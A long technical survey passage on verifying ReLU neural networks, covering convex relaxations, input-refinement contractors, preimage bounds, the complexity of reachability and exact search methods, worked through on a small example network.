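A triangle encloses an unstable ReLU more tightly than the two parallel lines do. The inequalities h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half the area of the band. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), this is the smallest possible convex enclosure when only l and u are known about the neuron. Solving a linear program with all three inequalities for every neuron gives the best bound they imply.

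For the example network, the linear program still gives y1 ≤ 3. At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons have z = 1 and output 1, but the triangle allows each of them to output 1.5. The point (z, output) = (1, 1.5) lies three quarters of the way from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), which corresponds to a mixture of the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for h1, and of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for h2. No single mixture of inputs produces both values, but the linear program allows them together because each neuron has a separate triangle.

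Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much such linear programs help in practice. They used more than 22 processor-years to solve them exactly for image classifiers, some with robust training and some without. The optimal bounds barely narrowed the gap between what faster methods could prove safe and what attacks could break. Choosing better slopes for the bounding lines therefore has limited value, since no choice of lines can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation.

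But the barrier applies only to methods that describe each neuron by its total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it with one neuron at a time, by bounding the ReLU in terms of the separate inputs that make up z. In the example network, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, so both 0 and x1 + x2 are at most 1 + x2. Similarly, both 0 and x1 − x2 are at most 1 − x2. This gives

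y1 = h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact and excludes region D without splitting. In deeper layers, the separate inputs are themselves hidden neurons. Treating their ranges as a box brings back some of the dependency problem.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once. For the example network, one such inequality is

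h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

The left side is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is linear, so checking the four corners of the input square is enough. Both sides equal 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both equal 0 at the other two corners. The inequality implies that h1 + h2 is at most 2. This bound, together with h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0, describes exactly the triangle of hidden values that occur, so the output enclosure is the reachable set itself and settles A, B and D in one pass.

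Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, turned this idea into k-ReLU, a framework that jointly encloses groups of k ReLUs in the same layer. The number of groups makes this difficult, since a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 groups of three, and each needs its own convex hull. Later tools divide the layer into parts and use only some of the groups in each. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* points out that developers make these choices by trial and error, and that some groups add nothing because other groups already imply their inequalities.

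Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, add joint inequalities only for a few neurons. They choose these neurons with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split, reasoning that the separate bounds on these neurons are too loose. All other neurons keep single lines with adjustable slopes. On fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems and took 17% less time with this addition than in its basic version. The selected inequalities were therefore worth the extra computation on these classifiers, but these figures don't compare the method with other verifiers.

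*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) is a theoretical study of exact descriptions for one or two neurons that share an input t between −1 and 1. Its results cover networks with one hidden layer. For one neuron, the triangles at t = −1 and t = 1 are enough, because mixtures of the two give the whole convex hull. The paper builds the two-neuron description from the same end slices. In the example network, the triangles at the ends of x1 shrink to line segments, since neither ReLU switches there.

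*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a single-layer network that multi-neuron relaxations bound exactly, but a trained network may not have that form. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations are incomplete in general, however much computation they use.

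A relaxation that handles one layer at a time can fail even on a network with a single input x between −1 and 1. Let h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). One of them is always 0, so the pairs (h1, h2) form an L-shape, and the smaller value is always 0. The convex hull of the L, which is the smallest convex set containing it, also includes (0.5, 0.5). If the next layers compute the smaller value as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), the relaxation allows an output of 0.5, which the network never produces. Joint inequalities for the first layer cannot remove that point because it lies in the convex hull. Splitting the input range at x = 0 removes it, since each half of the L is a straight line segment. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that completeness can be achieved in general by partitioning the input range into convex pieces in this way, or by rewriting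 the network in an equivalent form.

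## Discarding inputs that cannot reach the region

The methods so far use the region only to test a finished enclosure. A method can also work backwards from the region to discard inputs that cannot reach it, and compute tighter bounds on the rest, before it splits anything. For example, an output in region D has y1 = h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. Neither hidden neuron can exceed 2, so both must be at least 0.5, which in turn restricts the inputs.

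### Interval contractors

In interval analysis, a procedure that shrinks a box in this way is called a contractor. Given a box and some constraints, it returns a box that lies inside the original and still contains every point of the original that satisfies the constraints. (Interval analysts call the second property completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of a verification method.) If the new box is empty, no point in the original box satisfies the constraints.

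Suppose h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and h1 has to be at least 1.5. The forward pass uses interval arithmetic to show that the sum lies in [−2, 2] and h1 in [0, 2], so the requirement leaves [1.5, 2] for h1. The backward pass undoes the operations in reverse order. A positive ReLU output equals its input, so x1 + x2 must also lie in [1.5, 2]. Since each input is at most 1, the other must be at least 0.5. This leaves one sixteenth of the input square. If h1 could be 0, the ReLU step would give no lower bound on the sum, because every negative sum produces 0.

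Discarding inputs in this way shows that the network's output cannot enter region A. If y1 is at least 3.5, both hidden neurons must be at least 1.5. The first reaches 1.5 only if x2 ≥ 0.5, and the second only if x2 ≤ −0.5. No value of x2 meets both conditions, so the box of remaining inputs is empty.

Region D takes longer to exclude. To reach D, both neurons must be at least 0.5, which confines x2 to [−0.5, 0.5]. On this smaller box, neither neuron exceeds 1.5, so both must be at least 1, which leaves only x2 = 0. A third forward pass then gives y1 ≤ 2, which excludes D. Bisection with the same arithmetic needed 15 boxes even when it split only x2.

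### Constraints on shared factors

Koller and colleagues do the same with zonotopes. The input box and the output zonotope share factors, so an inequality on the outputs is also an inequality on the inputs, apart from the error terms that unstable neurons add.

Suppose the region contains the outputs with Ay ≤ b, and the output zonotope has centre c. Let G contain the generators that belong to the input factors, and let E contain those that belong to the error factors. Proposition 2 of the paper states that every input that reaches the region has factors β with

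(AG)β ≤ b − Ac + |AE|1,

where 1 is a vector of ones, so that |AE|1 adds up each row of |AE|. On the left, AG describes how the inputs affect the quantities in the region's inequalities. On the right, b − Ac is the room that the region leaves when all factors are zero. The last term is the most that the error factors could contribute towards reaching the region. The proof writes an output in the region as c + Gβ + Eγ, moves the error part AEγ to the right-hand side, and replaces it with its most favourable value.

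In the example network, y1 = 1 + x1 + β3/2 + β4/2, where β3 and β4 are error factors. Region D is −y1 ≤ −2.5. The two error terms add at most 1 to y1, so an input that reaches D must satisfy −x1 ≤ −2.5 + 1 + 1 = −0.5, which means x1 ≥ 0.5.

The zonotope for the whole square gave y1 ≤ 3, which was inconclusive. On the reduced box, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper line for each ReLU is now 0.8z + 0.4, and adding the two gives

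y1 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This excludes D without a split.

The table compares splitting with repeated shrinking for regions of the form y1 ≥ t. The splitting columns give the number of boxes under the longest-side rule, and the shrinking columns give the number of forward passes.

| Region | Splitting, intervals | Shrinking, intervals | Splitting, linear bounds | Shrinking, zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
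| y1 ≥ 3.5 (A) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y1 ≥ 2.5 (D) | 29 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| y1 ≥ 2.1 | 125 | 11 | 25 | 5 |
| y1 ≥ 2.01 | 1,021 | 101 | 53 | 8 |

The interval contractor removes a strip of width t − 2 from each side of the x2 range on every round, so it needs many rounds when t − 2 is small. The zonotope version more than halves the remaining range of x1 each round. In larger networks, the error terms can be so large that the inequality holds for every input in the box. The method then cannot discard any inputs until the box is split into smaller ones.

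Refinement cannot empty the box for region C (y1 ≥ 1.8), because some inputs reach C. Repeated rounds raise the lower bound on x1 towards 0.78, while the smallest x1 among inputs that reach C is 0.8. Nearly half of the inputs in the remaining box reach C, compared with one in twenty in the original square, so a witness is easier to find. The output zonotope of a reduced box has to contain only the reachable outputs that lie in the region, rather than the whole reachable set.

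If the region is an intersection of half-spaces, each inequality gives its own constraint on the input. For region B, y1 ≤ 0.5 gives x1 ≤ 0.5, and y2 ≥ 1 gives x2 ≥ 0. If the region is a union, each member needs its own refinement, because an input that cannot reach one member may still reach another.

Most constraints are slanted, so the remaining inputs do not form a box. One example in the paper ends with β1 − β2 ≥ 1, which leaves only a triangle of the square of factors. Finding the tightest box around such a set generally takes two linear programs per dimension. Koller and colleagues instead solve each inequality for one factor at a time, setting the other factors to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, as in the backward pass of a contractor. In the example, this gives β1 ≥ 0 and β2 ≤ 0. On 45 ACAS Xu problems, the linear programs took 823 seconds per problem on average,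 and the faster method took 1 second. The average number of subproblems was almost the same, at 277.0 with the linear programs and 277.6 with the faster method.

### What refinement saved in practice

Koller and colleagues ran their verifier with and without refinement on ACAS Xu and on safeNLP, the competition's sentence classifier with 30 inputs. With refinement, the verifier splits an undecided problem and applies eight rounds of refinement to each part. The averages cover only problems that both versions solved, because problems solved by only one version would distort that version's average.

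| | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | safeNLP, without | safeNLP, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Largest number of subproblems | 133,438 | 36,134 | 293,304 | 114,065 |
| Longest time for one iteration | 119 ms | 303 ms | 54 ms | 89 ms |
| Average time per problem | 0.7 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Longest time for one problem | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
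| Problems solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

On ACAS Xu, refinement reduced the number of subproblems by 60%, but the verifier still took slightly longer on average. Most of these problems were already quick to solve, so refinement saved time only on the hardest ones. It also slowed the verifier on two other benchmarks with few inputs. On one of them, which has two inputs, it reduced the average number of subproblems only from 118 to 111 and nearly doubled the average time. It saved time on the five benchmarks with more inputs. This is consistent with how much computation input splitting needs, which is low with five inputs and prohibitive with many.

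### Enclosing the preimage

The preimage of U is the set of inputs in X whose outputs lie in U. Refinement computes an enclosure of this set, and an empty enclosure proves avoidance. Some researchers want the preimage itself, for example to find the states from which a controller would steer into an obstacle.

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, enclose it with half-spaces. Their algorithm, INVPROP, chooses a direction in the input space and computes how far the preimage can extend that way. Suppose we want the smallest x1 in the preimage of region D. There, 2.5 − y1 is never positive, so for any γ ≥ 0,

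x1 ≥ x1 + γ(2.5 − y1).

Since y1 ≤ x1 + 2, the right-hand side is at least x1 + γ(0.5 − x1). With γ = 1 this equals 0.5, the same bound as before. With γ = 0 the region has no effect, and the bound is the original −1. INVPROP finds good multipliers by gradient ascent, and any nonnegative value gives a valid bound.

The algorithm also uses the region to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Those bounds depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until the bounds stop improving. Kotha and colleagues tested it on a controller with two state variables, looking for states that lead into an obstacle up to ten steps later. The enclosure it produced had 1.46 times the volume of the preimage (the set of all such states), as estimated from a million samples. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took more than twice as long and produced an enclosure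 with 4,021 times the preimage's volume.

The gains for robustness were smaller. On four classifiers of handwritten digits with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN proved 149 cases without INVPROP and 154 with it. On 116 difficult object-detection problems, the count rose from 48 to 54. Refining every layer takes time quadratic in the depth, so Kotha and colleagues refined only the last two hidden layers of the object detector in its robustness tests.

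An enclosure of the preimage cannot prove that any input reaches the region. That requires a set inside the preimage. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) builds such a set from polytopes, choosing the slopes of the linear bounds to make each polytope as large as possible. Because the polytopes do not overlap, their volumes can be added to give a guaranteed minimum share of inputs that reach the region. This is useful when some inputs are already known to reach it.

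*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) explains that the same linear bounds can provide both kinds of set. In the example network, the lower bound y1 ≥ 2·x1 has already shown that every input in the strip x1 ≥ 0.9 reaches region C. The upper bound y1 ≤ x1 + 2 shows that no input with x1 < −0.2 reaches C. After repeated refinement raises this limit from −0.2 to about 0.78, the bounds show that at least 5% and at most about 11% of the inputs reach C. The true share is 5.25%.

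Provable preimage bounds remain hard to compute for large networks. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) attribute this to #P-hardness, the difficulty of counting all the solutions to a problem rather than finding one. They instead use randomized decision trees to propose input regions, with statistical guarantees that are weaker than a proof.

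### Input clipping

α,β-CROWN now shrinks input boxes too. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, start from a linear bound that the verifier has already computed for the output. Even when this bound fails to prove avoidance for a whole box, it often does so for part of it. The verifier can then discard that part, at almost no extra cost.

Relaxed clipping, the simpler of their two procedures, solves the inequality for one input at a time. For a single linear constraint, this yields the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. Complete clipping keeps the slanted constraint and uses it directly when bounding hidden neurons. For the earlier constraint β1 − β2 ≥ 1, relaxed clipping leaves β1 in [0, 1] and β2 in [−1, 0], so the box alone gives only β1 − β2 ≥ 0, while complete clipping retains the bound of 1. With one constraint, complete clipping requires maximizing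 a piecewise linear function of a single multiplier, which can be done by sorting the breakpoints.

Zhou and colleagues also found that it is better to clip after splitting than before. The clipped box in this example cannot shrink further as a whole. But if we split it at β1 = 0.5, points in the half with β1 ≤ 0.5 can reach the region only if β2 ≤ −0.5, so clipping removes half of that half.

| ACAS Xu benchmark | Subproblems | Time |
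|---|---|---|
| Relaxed clipping before splitting | 3,124,100 | 151 s |
| Relaxed clipping after splitting | 2,557,715 | 150 s |
| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 s |

Without clipping, α,β-CROWN needed 7,154,387 subproblems. Complete clipping left the fewest but took longer than relaxed clipping, because each subproblem required more work. On harder problems, complete clipping was faster. For one flight controller, the verifier did not finish within its three-day limit without clipping, but it finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger version of the task, it finished only with complete clipping.

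### Checking only the boundary of the input box

For some networks, a verifier can ignore the interior of the input box. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that certain maps never send an interior point of the input set to the boundary of the output set. The boundary of the reachable set then comes entirely from the boundary of the input box. If the network could reach the region but no boundary input did, the reachable set would have to contain a whole connected piece of the region. This is impossible if every piece of the region extends to infinity, as regions A to D do. Checking only boundary inputs could, however, miss a small, bounded region in the middle of the reachable set.

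Liang and colleagues instead require the safe set, which is everything outside the region, to be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This is not enough in three dimensions, because the shell of a hollow ball is simply connected and the region could be the hollow. Convex safe sets, such as the boxes they use in their experiments, do not have this problem.

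They give two ways to establish the property:

- The network is a homeomorphism on the input box, which means that it is continuous and one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. This requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Liang and colleagues test it by using interval arithmetic to show that the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives is never zero. Strictly, this proves only that the network is one-to-one near each input, but that is sufficient for the boundary argument.
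- The network is an open map, which means that it sends open sets to open sets. This holds if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation functions are continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

In the first example, a network with two inputs, a uniform partition needed 10,000 boxes to prove safety, while 400 pieces of the boundary were enough. Cutting each side of an n-dimensional box into N parts gives Nⁿ cells and 2n·Nⁿ⁻¹ boundary pieces, so there are fewer boundary pieces than cells only when N is greater than 2n. With five inputs, that means more than ten parts per side, or over 100,000 cells in total. Using the boundary can still help with fewer cuts, because each face fixes one input, which tightens the bounds. For a model with 12 inputs, zonotope bounds proved safety from the uncut boundary but not from the uncut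 box.

When a network is not invertible on the whole box, one can discard only the interior parts where it is invertible. In one example, Liang and colleagues divided the input box into 40,000 cells and had to check the outputs of only 9,071. But they first had to test the derivatives on every cell, which offset part of the time saved. On another network, the total time fell from 47 seconds to 36, of which these tests took 10.

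Liang and colleagues report that almost all the networks they generated with random weights and non-increasing widths were open maps. This is expected because a random matrix almost always has full rank. They give no such count for trained networks. Ordinary ReLU networks do not meet the conditions because ReLU is constant for negative inputs. For instance, the example network maps the entire left-hand triangle of its input square to a single point. The ACAS Xu networks also widen from 5 inputs to 50 neurons in the first layer, so they would not meet the conditions even with a different activation function. In such cases, the method can start at a later layer and use the boundary of the hidden box there, if the remaining layers meet the conditions. On a small sigmoid network, this made the two output intervals about 5% and 10% narrower than plain interval arithmetic did.

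## Exact answers and what they cost

Most of the methods so far can run forever or end with "unknown" when the reachable set touches the region or comes very close to it. For ReLU networks, one procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. It goes through every combination of ReLUs being on or off. Fixing the combination makes the network affine, so linear programming can check whether the outputs for that combination enter the region. But each extra neuron can double the number of combinations, and complexity theory gives good reasons to think that every method has this kind of growth on some networks.

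### One linear program per pattern

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, call the decision problem REACH. An instance consists of a network with piecewise linear activation functions, a list of linear inequalities on the inputs and another on the outputs, all with rational numbers. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies the first list while its output satisfies the second. An input box and a polytope of outputs fit this form, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the network can reach the polytope from the box.

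An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU is on (its input z ≥ 0 and its output is z) or off (z ≤ 0 and its output is 0). Under a fixed pattern, every neuron's value is an affine function of the network's inputs, so the conditions on z are linear inequalities in those inputs. Linear programming can therefore determine in polynomial time whether any input with this pattern produces an output in the region.

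The example network has two unstable neurons and so four patterns, one for each triangle of the input square.

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | y1 | Largest y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right-hand triangle | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | top triangle | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | bottom triangle | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | left-hand triangle | 0 | 0 |

The largest y1 over all four patterns is 2, which rules out A, D and the region y1 > 2, on which bisection never finishes. The linear programs for the region y1 ≥ 2 return an input that reaches it, such as (1, 1). None of the four programs for region B has a solution.

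This procedure also shows that REACH is in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time. The certificate is the pattern, with one bit per ReLU, and solving the linear program checks it. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the certificate, since anyone can run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in that argument. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues had not shown, even in the extended version of their paper, that every "yes" has a certifying input with few enough digits.

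If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So a short witness exists whenever the network reaches the region, and the original certificate works after all. The 2022 proof covers every piecewise linear activation function, including functions that jump from one piece to the next.

An exact check of a network with k ReLUs requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs. If k is bounded by a constant, the total time is therefore polynomial in the problem size, however many inputs and weights there are.

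One input is enough to prove that a network reaches the region, but a proof that it avoids the region may have to cover a huge number of activation patterns. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, classes avoidance as coNP-complete for ReLU networks. If every true case of avoidance had a short proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

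One can show that REACH is as hard as any problem in NP by translating a known NP-hard problem into it, usually 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz and colleagues proposed building a network from small parts called gadgets, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

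- "not" computes 1 − x.
- "or" computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "and" adds up the values of the m clauses, so it gives m exactly when every clause has the value 1.

Sälzer and Lange illustrate this with the formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3). Setting X1 and X2 to true and X0 and X3 to false makes all three clauses true, so the input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives the output 3.

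The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, then every negated input is 0.5 too, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, and every "or" gadget outputs 1. The network's output would then indicate success for any formula, even one that no assignment satisfies. The construction therefore needs another gadget to rule out such inputs.

Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) with a small ε. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange noticed that the output at x = 2ε is 0. In fact, every x from 0 to 1 gives an output in the permitted range, so the gadget rules out nothing. They replaced it with

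ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. If the region requires this gadget to give 0 for every input and the clause values to add up to m, the network can reach the region exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Katz and colleagues also repaired their gadget in the extended version, in a slightly different way. The original claim that REACH is NP-complete was therefore correct, although both halves of its proof had errors.

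### Small networks and rough answers are hard too

One might hope that the problem becomes easy for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make it hard. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, let every input range from 0 to 1, and let the network compute

y = (sum of |xi − 1/2| over the variables) − (sum of ReLU(1 − s) over the clauses),

where s is the sum of the three values in a clause. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has 2n + m hidden neurons. The first sum is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty that vanishes only if no clause is false. So y reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Since y never exceeds n/2, one can take the half-space y ≥ n/2 as the region. This problem has the same form as those for regions A, C and D, with an input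 box, one hidden layer and a single inequality. Restricting the weights and biases doesn't help either. The problem remains hard if they can take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

A single output is also enough to express more complicated regions. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, show how to convert any region built from linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" into one inequality, by adding a few neurons for each part of the description. For region B (y1 ≤ 0.5 and y2 ≥ 1), the new output would be

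−ReLU(y1 − 0.5) − ReLU(1 − y2),

which is 0 inside B and negative everywhere else. A strict inequality needs an extra input, which stands for a small positive margin.

Approximating the range of a network's outputs can also be hard. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) proves this for networks whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. Finding the lowest and highest outputs, each with an error of at most δ, is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, one can answer "from 1/2 to 1/2" without looking at the network. The proof of NP-hardness turns a 3SAT formula into a network whose maximum output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. Large weights make this gap possible because they stretch an activation function until it looks almost like a step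 from 0 to 1. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks.

Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time enclosure method can keep its error below a fixed limit less than 1/2 on all such networks. Better enclosures can reduce the excess on particular networks, but interval arithmetic is loose partly because any fast method must be loose on some networks.

All these results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to fly an aircraft may be much easier to verify. For example, Katz and colleagues proved property 3 on 42 networks with 300 ReLUs each.

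### How many patterns occur

Many activation patterns never occur for any input. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and these boundaries divide the space into pieces. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states that one layer with m neurons and d inputs creates at most on the order of mᵈ pieces, and never more than 2ᵐ.

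The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons and therefore 2⁵⁰ conceivable patterns, about 10¹⁵. But 50 flat boundaries divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can divide each of those pieces into at most 2.4 million smaller ones, so the limit after six layers is about 10³⁸, compared with 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns for all 300 neurons. Even 10³⁸ pieces are far too many for a search that visits every one.

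For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, visiting all the pieces takes time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), apart from a polynomial factor. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case under the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3SAT requires exponential time. With a fixed number of layers and inputs, the time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with both. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

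### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh have no linear pieces, so fixing a pattern does not reduce the problem to a linear program. Solving REACH then means deciding whether a system of equations and inequalities involving the exponential function has a real solution. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. Whether such an algorithm exists for statements that also use the exponential function has been an open problem since the 1950s, and Bollig still described it as open in 2026.

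According to *Verisig* (2018), REACH is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. A similar result holds for tanh. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, REACH is decidable even if the conjecture is false.

Isac and colleagues prove a connection in the other direction. An algorithm that could verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a function called NLReLU would solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU(x) is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The proof uses these functions to construct the logarithm, because for x between 0 and 1

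ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

where σ is the sigmoid and NLReLU supplies the last term. Logarithms then make it possible to express multiplication as addition. Since the proof depends on NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three, it doesn't show that networks with only sigmoid or tanh are equally hard to decide.

Bisection with interval arithmetic can settle whether a sigmoid network's outputs can reach the region if the reachable set stays a positive distance from the region or enters its interior. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always recognise the remaining case, in which the reachable set touches the region only at its boundary.

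If one allows a small error, the problem is decidable. Isac and colleagues cite Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska's result that this version is NP-complete. But Sälzer and Lange object to the hardness half of that proof because it treats all negative numbers as the same truth value. Addition does not preserve this, since adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues' hardness result for range approximation does not have this problem and also covers sigmoid and tanh.

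### Ways to organise the search

Exact methods for ReLU networks differ in how they avoid treating every on/off pattern separately. All of them benefit from interval bounds, which can show that a neuron is always on or always off, so they need to consider both states only for the remaining, unstable neurons. If we restrict the example network to inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between 0 and 1.5. Both neurons are then on, so a single linear program is enough to answer any question about this smaller box.

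Interval arithmetic often gives loose bounds in deeper layers, so a solver that relies on them treats many stable neurons as unstable. The answer is still exact, but each of these neurons can double the number of activation patterns to consider. Many exact solvers therefore compute tighter bounds before they start to search.

**Star sets.** A star set consists of all points

c + α1·v1 + α2·v2 + … + αq·vq

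whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 independently. An affine layer changes only c and the vectors. At an unstable neuron, the method makes two copies of the star. One gets the extra inequality z ≥ 0, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and has this neuron's output set to zero.

The input square of the example network starts as one star with the coefficients x1 and x2. The neuron h1 splits it in two, and h2 splits each half again. The four stars that reach the output are the filled triangle, its two sloping edges and the point (0, 0). Their union is exactly the reachable set. We can compare this set with any number of regions, and because the coefficients are the inputs, each star also shows which inputs reach a region. But the computation has to produce every star, even those far from the region. Within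 each star, interval bounds can again identify neurons that no longer need a split.

**Mixed-integer programs.** A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, output h and a switch t that is 0 or 1, the constraints are

z = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ u·(1 − t), 0 ≤ s ≤ −l·t.

If t = 0, then s = 0 and h = z, so the neuron is on. If t = 1, then h = 0 and s = −z, so it is off. One program describes all the on/off patterns, and a general-purpose solver searches through the values of the switches.

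Sälzer and Lange give this encoding with two "sufficiently large" constants in place of u and −l, and note that such constants may not exist if the inputs are unbounded. For an input box, interval arithmetic supplies these constants, which must be valid bounds. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both hidden neurons. Replacing u with 1 would cap both neurons at 1, and the solver would wrongly exclude the region y2 ≥ 1.5, which the input (1, 1) reaches.

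Constants that are too large do not affect the answer, but they slow the search. A solver can rule out many patterns at once by letting a switch take any value between 0 and 1 and solving the resulting linear program. Eliminating t and s from the constraints gives the triangle relaxation, which gets looser as the constants grow. With the constants −4 and 4 for the example network, the solver would have to set some switches to 0 or 1 before it could exclude even region A.

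A **hybrid zonotope** is a set described with two kinds of factors: some range from −1 to 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and others can only be −1 or 1. All the factors must satisfy a list of linear equations. A single hybrid zonotope can represent the union of an exponential number of polytopes. It is compact because the search through these polytopes is postponed until one checks whether the set meets a region, which requires solving a mixed-integer program.

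*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for networks whose hidden values at one time step feed into the next. The method first computes interval bounds for each layer with CROWN. A neuron that these bounds show is always on or always off contributes a single line segment, and only an unstable neuron, which the bounds leave undecided, needs a switch. Users can also limit the number of switches. The method then ranks the unstable neurons in all layers by the area of their triangle relaxations and replaces some of them with those triangles until it meets the limit, which gives an enclosure instead of the exact set.

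Reluplex, a satisfiability solver by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It has separate variables for the input and output of each ReLU and lets them violate h = max(0, z) temporarily. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only if that neuron needs repeated repairs, so many neurons are never split. The solver also derives new bounds on the variables as it runs, which can show that a neuron has become stable. Its successor, Marabou, combines this approach with other ways to compute bounds.

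### Branch and bound on neurons

Most current verifiers use branch and bound on the activation pattern, a procedure described in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). It works like the search over input boxes, but the verifier splits on an unstable neuron instead of cutting an undecided box. This creates one subproblem with the neuron on and another with it off.

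For region D (y1 ≥ 2.5), the triangle relaxation of the example network first gives y1 ≤ 3, which is not enough. If h1 is off, y1 equals h2 and is at most 2, so this subproblem is finished. If h1 is on, then

y1 ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1,

which still allows y1 = 3 at the input (1, 1). The verifier therefore splits h2 as well. With h2 on, y1 = 2·x1, and with h2 off, y1 = x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2, so the search ends after 5 subproblems, including the original one. It never had to consider what h2 does when h1 is off.

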